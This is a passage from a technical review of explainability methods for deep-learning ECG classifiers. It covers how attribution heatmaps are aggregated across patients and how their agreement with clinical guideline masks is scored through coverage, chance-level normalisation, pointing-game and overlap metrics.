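Wagner and colleagues instead took the 100 recordings with the highest score for each diagnosis, because these should show most clearly which features the network uses. They selected by score rather than by label, so the 100 can include confident false positives, and they report how many of the 100 patients had the diagnosis. Taking only the highest scores also leaves out borderline cases. If a disease has a common form that scores about 0.95 and a rarer one that scores about 0.7, the top 100 may all have the common form, and the combined map won't show how the network detects the rarer one.

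A researcher can also keep every case, including the errors. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) studied a network that another team had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They gave it 200 recordings each of atrial fibrillation, LBBB and healthy hearts from Chinese hospitals, and explained its scores with Integrated Gradients.

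The network missed 16 of the 200 patients with atrial fibrillation. In several of the missed recordings, most of the relevance fell on noise or on a slow drift of the trace, which suggests that the disturbance interfered with the classification. An analysis limited to true positives would have left these recordings out. It would have included another recording in which the relevance also fell on a disturbance but the network still gave atrial fibrillation a score of 0.90. A combined map could still easily hide the problem, because disturbances occur at a different point in each recording and averaging dilutes the relevance on them.

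It is safer to combine true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives separately, because in a single average the errors blur the pattern of the correct answers without being visible themselves. The healthy recordings were useful to Bender and colleagues because they showed what the network uses as evidence *against* a disease.

### Lining up the heartbeats

Averaging heatmaps by time since the start of the recording would line up one patient's R-peak with another's T wave, so researchers usually find the R-peaks, cut each recording into beats, and cut its heatmap at the same points.

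Wagner and colleagues used the same window as in their wave-height tests, from 300 milliseconds before each R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it. A fixed window preserves the true width of every wave, but it doesn't suit every ECG. If the PR interval is 320 milliseconds, as it can be in atrioventricular block, the P wave begins before the window does. At 120 beats per minute, the next R-peak falls at the end of the window.

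Gumpfer and colleagues avoided this by cutting from one R-peak to the next before resizing the beats. They then rearranged the pieces so that each beat runs from the P wave to the T wave. This keeps the whole beat, but the resizing changes the width of its waves.

They took two beats from each recording so that patients with fast heart rates didn't count more than others. Bender and colleagues avoided the same problem by averaging the beats within each recording before averaging over patients. Without a rule like this, a ten-second recording at 120 beats per minute would contribute twice as many beats as one at 60.

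Cutting also excludes some patients. To get two complete beats from a four-second excerpt, Gumpfer and colleagues required at least three detectable QRS complexes. At 40 beats per minute the complexes are 1.5 seconds apart, so some excerpts contain only two. Atrioventricular block, one of the conditions they were studying, often slows the heart, so this rule could remove some of the most severe cases.

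Errors in locating the R-peak blur the average heatmap. Suppose every heatmap has a single spike of relevance one reading wide, and the detected R-peak is off by up to two readings in either direction. The average then shows a low hump five readings wide and a fifth as high. A reader might conclude that the network uses a broad stretch of the signal, even though it uses a single point in every patient.

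Wagner and colleagues also tried a second approach that doesn't need a standard beat. They trained another network to divide the ECG into 24 segments, some of which are single points such as the R-peak and others the stretches between them. For each reading, this network gives a probability for every segment instead of a firm decision. A firm decision sometimes missed the single points altogether. The relevance of a segment is then a weighted average of the attributions:

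$$m_{l,k} = \frac{\sum_t s_{t,l,k}\; a_{t,l}}{\sum_t s_{t,l,k}}$$

Here $a_{t,l}$ is the attribution at time $t$ in lead $l$, and $s_{t,l,k}$ is the probability that this reading belongs to segment $k$. Suppose three readings have attributions of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and their probabilities of belonging to the ST segment are 1, 0.5 and 0. The segment's relevance is (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.4. A whole recording gives a table with 12 rows and 24 columns, which a researcher can compare between patients even if their heart rates differ.

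Dividing by the summed probabilities makes $m_{l,k}$ an average per reading rather than a total, which favours short segments. If the R-peak is one reading with an attribution of 0.9 and the ST segment is ten readings of 0.3 each, the R-peak ranks higher (0.9 against 0.3), although the ST segment has over three times as much relevance in total (3.0 against 0.9). Both figures are correct, but a researcher needs the total to find where most of the relevance falls.

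As Wagner and colleagues note, both approaches lose whatever changes from beat to beat, such as irregular spacing.

### What the combined maps showed

Wagner and colleagues made combined maps for a small and a deep network using saliency, the attribution method that had done best in their tests. The table lists the main areas of high relevance. A Q wave is a downward stroke before the R-peak. The infarctions are old and have left a scar.

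| Condition | Highest relevance | What doctors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | R-peaks in V5, V1 and V6; ST segment in V1 | R wave in V5 plus S wave in V1 over 3.5 mV in total |
| LBBB (complete) | V1: R-peak, second half of the P wave, end of the PR interval, start of the ST segment | QRS complex of at least 120 ms; mostly downward QRS in V1 |
| Infarction of the front wall | V1 and V2, from the start of the QRS complex to the R-peak | Entirely downward QRS in V1–V3 |
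| Infarction of the lower wall | Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III | Longer and deeper Q waves in II, III and aVF |

The infarctions match best, with relevance in nearly the right leads and on the right part of the beat, and the two networks' maps look much alike. For hypertrophy, the relevance on the R-peaks fits the rule, but the maps show little on the S waves, which the rule also uses. Some patients may also have had ischaemia, since Wagner and colleagues point out that the two labels overlap. A combined map for one disease can therefore include signs of another that often accompanies it.

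The match is weakest for LBBB, because some of the relevance falls on the P wave and the end of the PR interval, before the QRS complex begins. The map also can't show whether the networks measure the width of the QRS complex, which is the main criterion. Wagner and colleagues used their concept test to check this, and it indicated that both networks use a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds as evidence for LBBB.

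Bender and colleagues averaged their heatmaps at three levels of detail: per recording, per lead, and per moment of an average beat. At the coarsest level, they found that a recording's average relevance rises with the network's score. This has to happen with Integrated Gradients because of completeness, which means that the relevance values add up to the change in the score from the reference input. A recording's average relevance is that change divided by its 49,152 readings, so it adds no information beyond the score.

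The averages per lead are more informative. Relevance was higher in the patients than in the healthy group in every lead, and the gap was widest in V1 for both diseases. For LBBB, relevance in V4 to V6 was typically near zero, although a broad, notched R wave in V5 and V6 is one of the standard signs. Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned this sign. Wagner and colleagues used different networks, training data and attribution methods, and their maps for LBBB also concentrate on V1, which makes it more likely that networks recognise LBBB mainly from that lead.

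The average beats showed the evidence against each disease. When the network scored healthy recordings for atrial fibrillation, the P wave had strongly negative relevance, which makes sense because atrial fibrillation eliminates the P wave. When it scored them for LBBB, the T wave had strongly negative relevance. In LBBB, the T wave usually points the opposite way to the QRS complex, and the network seems to treat a T wave in the normal direction as a sign of health. In the LBBB patients, the reversed T wave had only slightly positive relevance, so someone who looked only at true positives would have concluded that the T wave hardly matters to this network.

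Bender and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis on PTB-XL. But neither they nor Wagner and colleagues compared the maps with a chance level, and both groups judged for themselves whether the maps agreed with clinical rules. Their maps therefore show how the networks behave over many patients but don't measure how well that behaviour matches the guidelines.

### Scaling and filtering

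Raw attributions can differ greatly in size between recordings for reasons unrelated to where the relevance lies. One reason is the sigmoid that produces the final score $p$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a score of 0.7 but 0.0099 at 0.99. If a researcher averages the gradients of the final score, a recording scored 0.7 counts about 21 times as much as one scored 0.99 with the same gradients before the sigmoid. Bender and colleagues avoided this by explaining the network's output before the sigmoid.

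Another solution is to rescale each heatmap. Gumpfer and colleagues divided the positive relevance by its highest value, so that every map ran from 0 to 1, and then discarded everything below 0.05 as background noise. This sounds harmless, but small values can add up. Take a heatmap with one step at 1 and 100 steps at 0.04:

| | Relevance before filtering | Share | Relevance after filtering | Share |
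|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 100% |
| 100 steps at 0.04 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0% |

If the single step is the R-peak and the 100 steps are in the ST segment, the filter reduces the ST segment's share of the relevance from 80% to zero. The heatmap would then make the ST segment seem irrelevant.

The filter therefore removes the most from methods that produce a few sharp peaks over a wide, faint background. Gumpfer and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of recordings and on the edges of the masks, but neither check varied the 0.05 threshold. It would be easy to repeat the analysis with no threshold and with a few different ones. If the ranking of the methods changed, the original ranking would partly be a result of the filter.

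Dividing by the highest value also makes the whole map depend on one reading. If a disturbance receives ten times as much relevance as any part of the heartbeat, the heartbeat's values shrink to at most 0.1, and the filter removes everything below 0.05. Dividing by a high percentile, such as the 99th, makes the scale less sensitive to a short disturbance.

The choice of scale also affects how much each recording counts. If each map is divided by its highest value, a map with relevance spread over 100 steps can total close to 100, while a map with one sharp spike totals about 1, so the spread-out map dominates any sum of the two. Dividing each map by its total instead gives every recording the same weight. The better choice depends partly on whether the final score pools relevance across recordings or averages a separate score for each.

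Heatmap plots should use the same colour scale for all 12 leads. Bender and colleagues scaled each lead separately in their plot of a single patient. This makes details within a lead easier to see, but every lead then shows a strong colour somewhere, even if it barely affected the network's output.

### Positive and negative relevance

Suppose a point in the ST segment has a relevance of +0.6 in half the patients and −0.6 in the other half. The average is zero, so the point looks irrelevant, even though it strongly influenced the score in every patient. Bender and colleagues warn that their own averages can be near zero either because the relevance is low or because strong positive and negative values cancel.

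Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.6 and prevents the cancellation, but it also hides the split. Keeping only positive relevance, as Gumpfer and colleagues did, gives 0.3. Each of these averages confuses some situations that are quite different:

| Relevance at the same point | Average | Average of absolute values | Average of positive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 in half the patients, −0.6 in the rest | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
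| +0.6 in all patients | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 in all patients | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| +0.6 in half the patients, 0 in the rest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| +0.3 in all patients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 in all patients | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary average is the same for the first and last rows, and the average of absolute values is the same for the first three. All three averages are the same whether every patient has a relevance of 0.3 or half have 0.6 and the other half have 0.

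Such a split could easily occur in ischaemia, which can either raise or lower the ST segment. Let $x$ be the height of the ST segment relative to its normal level, and suppose the network's score is $f(x) = |x|$, so that deviation in either direction counts as evidence. The gradient is +1 in patients with a raised segment and −1 in patients with a lowered one, so with equal numbers of each, the average is zero. Multiplying each gradient by the sign of $x$ before averaging makes it +1 in every patient. Gumpfer and colleagues give avoiding this cancellation as one reason the SIGN variants combine well across patients whose beats have different shapes. Their own procedure removes negative relevance first, so the gradients of patients with a lowered segment would disappear instead of cancelling the others.

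Taking absolute values causes a further problem when the heatmaps are noisy. As a researcher adds patients, random noise in signed maps averages out towards zero, but the absolute value of noise is never negative, so it averages to a constant background. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves a background of about 0.08, however many patients there are. Wagner and colleagues rightly say that combining maps makes saliency less noisy, but a smooth, faint colour over the whole beat may still come entirely from noise.

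A histogram avoids most of these confusions because it keeps the whole distribution. Gumpfer and colleagues drew one for every moment of the beat, with time on the horizontal axis, relevance on the vertical axis, and colour showing how many beats had that relevance at that moment. If they had kept the negative values, the split in the first row of the table would appear as two bands at +0.6 and −0.6. Bender and colleagues plotted the variance between recordings next to each average. This is simpler and also shows the split, because the variance would be 0.36 instead of 0.

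Even a histogram for each moment doesn't show which values belong to the same patient. If half the heatmaps mark the ST segment and half mark the T wave, the histograms are the same whether every patient has exactly one of the two marked, or half the patients have both marked and the rest have neither. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to summarise subgroups separately, such as patients with a raised ST segment and patients with a lowered one. As with methods and masks, it's best to choose the subgroups before looking at the heatmaps. If nobody knows which subgroups to expect, a program can cluster the heatmaps, which researchers also do to look for shortcuts.

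### Pooling by image region

Photographs have no equivalent of the R-peak for aligning heatmaps. A dog's eyes can be anywhere in the picture, so averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel would produce a blur in the middle. A researcher can instead label the parts in each picture and average over all parts with the same label.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, call their version Segment Attribution Tables. A separate program finds named regions, such as "eyes" or "ears", in each photograph. The method averages the relevance of the pixels in each region, takes the absolute value and ranks the regions. Because it averages first, positive and negative pixels cancel out, and a region with a mixture of both ranks low. Hinns and Martens chose this so that regions that clearly push the decision one way rank above noisy ones.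 But the cancellation can also hide a region in which one half has positive relevance and the other half has negative relevance.

Not every photograph contains every region, so there are two ways to combine the tables. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs have a watermark, with an average relevance of 0.5. Averaging only over those 20 gives 0.5, while counting the other 80 as zero gives 0.1. Ranking regions by the first average could put one that occurs in a single odd photograph at the top of the list, while using the second could put a rare shortcut near the bottom. Hinns and Martens report both rankings and the number of photographs in which the program found each region.

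They tested the method on networks trained to tell horses from zebras. They added a watermark to a corner of some zebra photographs and varied the share that had one. The watermark stood out clearly in the combined tables when at least 15% of the training zebras had it. Differences in accuracy were a less sensitive sign of the problem. With 25% of the zebras marked, the networks' accuracy on test photographs with and without the watermark differed by only 3.6%, though the gap eventually grew to 50% as the watermark became more common in training.

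The experiment made detection easier than usual. All the zebras in the test set had a watermark, and "watermark" was one of the 12 names that Hinns and Martens told the program to look for. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark might not have included it. The program can also choose regions by itself, but the results then depend on what it recognises.

This dependence can make attribution methods seem to agree. Hinns and Martens compared six methods on 100 photographs of chihuahuas and found similar rankings, with facial features at the top. They warn that this agreement may be misleading, because regions that the program finds more often tend to rank higher whichever method is used.

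### Pooling by word

Words are a natural unit for pooling attributions in text. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that identifies the type of cancer from pathology reports for American cancer registries. The registries require 97% accuracy, so the network abstains when its confidence is low. For cell type, it abstained on 79% of reports.

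Dhaubhadel and colleagues calculated gradient times input for every word and summed the values for repeated words within each report. This turns each report into a row of numbers, one for each important word. They did this for about 13,000 reports on lung cancer and as many on breast cancer, including those the network misclassified or abstained on. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most between reports, to plot each report as a dot in two dimensions.

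In the lung reports that the network answered, the dots form three arms, one each for adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and small cell carcinoma. The position of the errors suggests their cause. Some lie on an arm, which means the report mentions only the type the network chose, so the official label may come from other documents or be wrong. Others lie beside an arm because the report contains words for two types. Dhaubhadel and colleagues read all 29 reports the network had wrongly called squamous cell carcinoma, and the texts supported this interpretation.

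They also traced errors to reports with too little information and to overlapping labels. Squamous cell carcinoma, for example, is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma, but the network had to treat the two as unrelated. Averaging over correct answers would not have revealed any of these problems. But the plots don't show how common each kind of error is, because the researchers took at most 1,000 reports for each combination of true and predicted type. The researchers also haven't yet shown that acting on these findings improves the network.

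Adding up the values for a word discards its context. "Small" supports one diagnosis in "small cell" and a different one in "non-small cell", and the values can cancel if both phrases occur in the same report. The remedy is to keep "small cell" and "non-small cell" as separate entries. Averaging signed relevance over patients has the same problem and a similar remedy.

### Choosing a few explanations to represent the rest

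A researcher can look for a few explanations that also work for other cases, instead of averaging all of them. In the ST segment example, where $f(x) = |x|$, the average slope is zero, which describes no patient. But the explanation for one patient with a raised segment, $f(x) = x$, is correct for every such patient, and $f(x) = -x$ is correct for all the others, so these two explanations can replace hundreds.

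Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, automate this search. Their procedure needs explanations that can make predictions, such as a simple formula that imitates the network near one case. A heatmap that only ranks the parts of the input isn't enough. The procedure works as follows:

1. Make a simple model for each of several hundred cases.
2. Use every simple model to predict the network's output for every case, and record the errors.
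3. Pick the simple model that helps most, either by reducing the average error or by predicting more cases to within a set tolerance.
4. Add the model that brings the largest further improvement, and repeat until there are as many as the user wants.

Picking one model at a time might miss the best combination, but Seppäläinen and colleagues show that it always achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. It came close to the best in their experiments on 12 datasets, all tables of measurements. In the examples they highlight, five simple models approximated the network on new cases about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better.

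Matching the full set of local explanations can be a low standard. On one dataset about people's incomes, a single simple model for everyone imitated the network better on new cases than the full sets of local explanations did, though it was accurate enough for only about 60% of people. The procedure also has to choose one of the five models for each new case, and Seppäläinen and colleagues used the one that fits the most similar known case. Finding that case would be difficult with raw ECGs, because two identical heartbeats can differ greatly when compared point by point if one starts a few readings later. One would first have to line up the beats or replace them with measurements such as QRS duration.

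### Explaining groups of similar cases

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proposes an approach between explaining one case and explaining the whole dataset. Amoukou and Brunel object to building on local Shapley values because these can give importance to a feature that has no effect in the case being explained.

In a simplified version of their example, a model outputs measurement A for men and measurement B for women. Half the patients are men, and both measurements average zero. For a man, changing B never changes the output, but the Shapley value of B is a quarter of B's value. This is because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. In half of those orders, B is revealed before the patient's sex, when there is still a 50% chance that the output depends on B. Some people may want an explanation to include that possibility, but a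 doctor who asks what mattered for this man probably doesn't.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures importance by training one model with all the inputs and another without input $j$, then calculating how much worse the prediction for each patient becomes. It then groups patients for whom the same inputs matter and gives each patient the average importance within the group. In the example, leaving out A makes predictions worse only for men, and leaving out B makes them worse only for women. R-LOCO would separate these two groups and give B no importance for men, while an average over all patients would give A and B equal importance.

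The grouping also avoids much of the instability of single explanations, because every result is an average over many patients. But the method trains a new model for every input it leaves out, so it shows which inputs help to predict the diagnosis, not which ones a particular network uses. On an ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so a new model could do equally well without it, and the method would give lead III no importance even if the original network relied on it completely.

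## Scoring agreement with the guideline

After combining the heatmaps and drawing a reference mask, a researcher can measure how well the two agree instead of judging by eye. Gumpfer and colleagues use coverage for this, which is easy to calculate but depends on the width of the mask, the weight given to each recording and the conditions included in the study.

### Coverage and chance level

For one attribution method and one condition,

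$$\mathrm{Cov} = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{in}} + R_{\text{out}}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the total positive relevance inside the mask and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the total outside it, each added up over all heartbeats, leads and time steps. If the heatmaps contain 1,000 units of positive relevance and 638 of them fall in the ST mask, coverage is 63.8%.

The same ratio has other names in research on images. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, calculate it for each image separately and call it relevance mass accuracy. *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it the "energy-based pointing game". Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, instead report the share outside the mask, which they call the false positive attribution rate.

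A wide mask catches more relevance by luck than a narrow one. The chance level, which is the random heatmap's coverage, ranged from 31.9% for the bundle branch blocks to 38.1% for ischaemia. A coverage of 36% is therefore slightly better than chance for a bundle branch block and slightly worse for ischaemia. Normalised coverage corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{NCov} = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov} - \mathrm{chance}}{100 - \mathrm{chance}}$$

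The numerator is the improvement over chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. For the two versions of LRP that disagreed so strongly about ischaemia, the calculation is:

| Coverage | Calculation | Normalised coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 63.8% | (63.8 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = 25.7 / 61.9 | 41.5% |
| 4.6% | (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = −33.5 / 61.9 | about −54% |

The first version scores about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. The second scores so far below chance that it must systematically assign relevance elsewhere.

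Without this correction, scores for different conditions are hard to compare. Geiger and colleagues tested reference inputs for Integrated Gradients on three kinds of medical image. Even with the best reference inputs, 85% of the relevance fell outside the mask on chest X-rays, compared with 60% on brain scans. The X-ray result is not necessarily worse, because if the abnormality covers only 3% of an X-ray, 15% of the relevance inside the mask is five times the chance level.

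Random numbers are also a weak baseline. A copy of the ECG used as a heatmap contains no information about the network, yet its normalised coverage for right bundle branch block is 42.3%, because the mask covers the tallest part of the beat. The plain gradient has a normalised coverage of 53.1%, calculated from a raw coverage of 68.1%. Replacing chance in the formula with the ECG's raw coverage of 60.7% lowers the gradient's score to (68.1 − 60.7) / (100 − 60.7), or 19%. Gumpfer and colleagues report the ECG's scores but normalise only against random numbers, and I would want to see a method beat both baselines.

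### How low a score can go

A perfect heatmap always scores 100%, but the lowest possible score depends on the mask. If no relevance falls inside, coverage is 0 and normalised coverage is −chance / (100 − chance):

| Mask | Chance level | Lowest possible score | Score at half of chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemia | 38.1% | −62% | −31% |
| Atrioventricular block | 34.0% | −52% | −26% |
| Bundle branch blocks | 31.9% | −47% | −23% |

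In the last column, the method puts half as much relevance in each mask as random numbers would. By that measure it does equally badly on every condition, but ischaemia gets the lowest score because its mask is the widest. Gumpfer and colleagues treat normalised scores as comparable across conditions. Scores of 0% and 100% are comparable, but negative scores are not fully so, and the lowest of several scores will tend to come from the largest mask.

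One remedy is to divide by the chance level whenever the score is negative, so that −100% always means no relevance in the mask. The LRP version with 4.6% coverage would then score −88%. With the published coverage figures, this change leaves every method's worst condition the same and hardly affects the order of the 13 methods. It would matter more if the masks differed more in size, because without it a mask that spans 10% of the beat can't score below −11%, while one that spans 60% can score as low as −150%.

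*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) instead corrects for size by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the region by the average inside. Chance is 1 for a region of any size, 0 means that all relevance is inside, and there is no upper limit. The two LRP versions would score about 0.35 and 13. The paper used this ratio to measure how much an image classifier relies on the background, so it treated a high value as a finding about the classifier. Gumpfer and colleagues use nearly the same quantity to judge attribution methods, which they can do only because they compare methods on the same network.

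### One ratio or an average of ratios

The coverage formula adds up relevance over all recordings before dividing. Suppose one recording has 10 units of positive relevance, 9 of them inside the mask, and another has only 1 unit, which falls outside the mask. Pooled coverage is 9/11, or 82%. Averaging the two recordings' coverages instead gives (90% + 0%) / 2 = 45%.

Pooling is right if the amount of relevance is meaningful. With unscaled contributions, for example, a recording with more positive relevance has more evidence for the diagnosis and arguably should count for more. Averaging is right if every patient should count equally, for instance when a hospital wants to know how well a typical patient's heatmap will agree with the guideline.

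Gumpfer and colleagues pool relevance across maps after dividing each map by its highest value, which lets spread-out maps outweigh maps with a sharp peak. For example, if one map has a relevance of 1 at 100 steps, 38 of them inside the mask, and another has a single spike of 1 inside the mask, pooled coverage is 39/101, or 39%, while the average coverage of the two maps is 69%. If each map were divided by its total instead, pooling and averaging would give the same answer.

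Averaging counts every recording equally, even one with almost no positive relevance, whose coverage may be pure noise. If a recording has no positive relevance at all, the ratio is 0/0. Arras and colleagues left out the cases where their Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere. Leaving them out is understandable, but an empty heatmap is also a failure of the method, so the number of excluded cases belongs next to the score.

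An average of 45% can also come from two very different groups, as in the example. A researcher can see this by calculating the coverage of each recording and plotting the distribution.

### Mean or worst case

With four conditions, each method has four normalised scores. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by the lowest of the four, the worst-case coverage. The choice matters for these two methods:

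| | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 44.2% | −37.7% |
| SmoothGrad, SIGN variant | 37.7% | 22.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 22.9% |

DeepSHAP has the better mean, and it ranks sixth of the 13 methods on that measure. On worst-case coverage it ranks second to last.

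The argument for using the worst-case score is that a hospital chooses one explanation method and applies it to patients with different conditions. High scores on bundle branch blocks don't help a patient with ischaemia, and averaging the scores can hide the method's failure on ischaemia.

The argument against using the minimum is that it depends heavily on which conditions are in the study. Nine of the 13 methods fall below chance on at least one of the four conditions. Without ischaemia, only three do, and DeepSHAP's worst case becomes 36.9%, above the 28.0% for the SIGN variant of SmoothGrad. Adding a condition can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, so worst cases from a study of four conditions and a study of 20 aren't comparable. Gumpfer and colleagues accept that their worst case covers only the conditions they examined.

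Two of those conditions are meant to catch methods that favour tall waves, so the minimum score partly tests for that bias. But 12 of the 13 methods score lowest on ischaemia, so worst-case coverage is mostly the ischaemia score. Gumpfer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the flatness of the ST segment. However, the PR interval is also nearly flat apart from the P wave, and only two methods fall below chance there. Ischaemia also has the widest mask and its own network, which may rely partly on something other than the ST segment. The network could explain why nearly all methods do worst on ischaemia, though not why their scores on it differ so much.

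A researcher who works on a single condition needs only the score for that condition. For a tool that has to handle many conditions, I think the worst score is the better headline figure, as long as the individual scores are reported with it.

### Measuring whether relevance follows signal size

Coverage shows that relevance falls outside the mask, but not where. Gumpfer and colleagues suspected that it fell on the tall waves, so they measured amplitude dependence separately. For each method and condition, they drew 500,000 readings at random and calculated the Spearman correlation between absolute relevance and absolute voltage. A value of 1 means that larger readings always get more relevance, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. Integrated Gradients had the highest average over the four conditions, at 0.69. The calculation needs no mask, so it also works for diagnoses without a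 usable guideline.

For methods that multiply by the input, however, the multiplication itself determines part of the result. In the five-reading example from the weight-randomisation test, the correlation between absolute relevance and absolute reading is 0.97 for both sets of random slopes. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and regard the low coverage on ischaemia as better evidence. A simple control would be to shuffle the slopes within each heartbeat before multiplying. Any correlation that remains comes from the multiplication, not the network.

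The correlation ignores signs, so it can't distinguish the plain gradient from its SIGN variant, which multiplies each slope by +1 or −1. The two must have almost the same correlation on any data, and their averages here are 0.08 and 0.07. Their normalised coverage on ischaemia differs much more, at 22.8% for the SIGN variant and −8.6% for the plain gradient, because coverage counts only positive relevance and the multiplication changes which readings are positive.

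An accurate heatmap can correlate strongly with the signal's amplitude. Tall R waves are a criterion for left ventricular hypertrophy, so an accurate heatmap for a network that uses them should follow amplitude to some extent. A low correlation doesn't show that a heatmap is accurate, since random numbers get 0. Gumpfer and colleagues conclude that reduced amplitude dependence is necessary but not sufficient for agreement with the guideline. "Necessary" may be too strong, because gradient times input had a correlation of 0.65 on ischaemia and still scored 15.5%, which is modest but above chance.

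### How far to trust the scores

A different set of patients would have given slightly different scores. Gumpfer and colleagues estimated how different with a bootstrap:

1. Draw recordings at random from the original set until the new set is the same size. The same recording can come up more than once.
2. Recalculate the normalised coverage for each condition and take the lowest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

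The best method's worst-case coverage was 41.5%, with a range of 40.0% to 43.1%. Drawing whole recordings matters because beats from the same patient look much alike. Drawing single beats would treat them as independent evidence and make the range too narrow. Drawing patients would be stricter still, since some patients in PTB-XL have more than one recording.

The SIGN variants of SmoothGrad and the gradient scored 22.9% (range 21.6–24.2%) and 22.8% (range 20.5–25.0%). Gumpfer and colleagues call the two indistinguishable because the ranges overlap almost entirely. They are surely right here, but overlap is generally a poor test when both methods explain the same recordings. A recording that is difficult for one method may also be difficult for the other, so a small difference between the methods can still be consistent. It is better to calculate the difference within each draw and check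 whether the range of these differences includes zero.

The second check was to move the edges of every mask outwards or inwards by 10 or 20 of the 500 steps, recalculating chance level each time. With shifts of up to 10 steps, the SIGN variants stayed above chance on all four conditions, while most methods that multiply by the input stayed below it on at least one. When the masks grew by 20 steps, several of those methods also rose above chance because the wider masks included part of the QRS complex. The same LRP variant ranked first at every setting.

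This check covers small errors in where the cardiologists put the boundaries. It moves both edges of a mask together, so it doesn't test for a misplaced mask. It also doesn't test masks limited to certain leads.

Neither check involves retraining, which is probably the largest gap. Gumpfer and colleagues trained one network per condition, all with the same architecture. The retraining test by Arends and colleagues showed that a new random start can change the maps considerably. Coverage may be steadier than single maps because it adds up relevance over a wide region and many patients. But a range of 40.0% to 43.1% describes one trained network, and a second network's coverage could easily fall outside it. Suh and colleagues handled this better, averaging their ECG results over five runs with different random starts and data splits.

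### Scoring the highest point or the overlap

Researchers who work with photographs often use the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). *There and Back Again* (2020) describes a version that counts a hit when the heatmap's highest point is on the object or within 15 pixels of it. The score is the share of hits for each kind of object, averaged over all kinds.

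Large objects are easy to hit, and Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image already does well. *There and Back Again* therefore also gives results for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than 25% of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The *Score-CAM* evaluation left out images in which the object fills more than half the frame. Both rules lower the chance level, though subtracting the chance level from the score would be more direct.

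Overlap scores compare two regions. The researcher first turns the heatmap into a region $A$, for example the readings with the highest relevance, and compares it with the mask $B$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If $A$ contains exactly as many readings as the mask, Dice is the share of the top-ranked readings that fall inside the mask, which Arras and colleagues call relevance rank accuracy.

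These scores can disagree with coverage and with each other. Take a beat of ten steps with a mask of three, and two heatmaps that each contain 10 units of relevance:

| | Heatmap 1 | Heatmap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance inside the mask | 6, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Relevance outside the mask | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| Dice, top three steps | 33% | 67% |
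| IoU, top three steps | 20% | 50% |

Heatmap 1 scores higher in the pointing game because of a single spike, and heatmap 2 scores higher on overlap because it fills the mask. Arras and colleagues object that IoU favors heatmaps that cover the whole object, even though a network may need only part of it. If a network measured the ST segment at one point, a perfectly accurate heatmap would have poor overlap with the mask.

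Suh and colleagues' results show the same split on real ECGs. They trained networks to spot premature beats in eight-second, single-lead recordings, and used each abnormal beat as the mask. Their localisation score is the IoU between the readings in the abnormal beats and the same number of top-ranked readings.

| | Pointing game | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.22 |
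| Random heatmap | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The two methods score almost the same on the highest point, but Grad-CAM scores much higher on overlap. Its coarse maps tend to fill a region as wide as a whole beat, so I would be cautious about concluding that it is more accurate. The mask is also debatable, because a network could recognise a premature beat partly from the short interval before it, some of which belongs to the previous beat.

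A score based on ranks can also miss faint relevance spread across the background, even when it adds up to a large share of the total. One of the maps that Geiger and colleagues tested, on pressure recordings of the gullet, was the difference between the patient's image and a generated healthy version. It had the best score in its comparison for ranking the pixels inside the mask above the rest (0.33, against 0.32 for the next best), but 87% of its relevance fell outside the mask, compared with 72% for the runner-up. Coverage is the better measure if a doctor will see the whole map, while a rank-based score is better if the software will display only the strongest few per cent of pixels.

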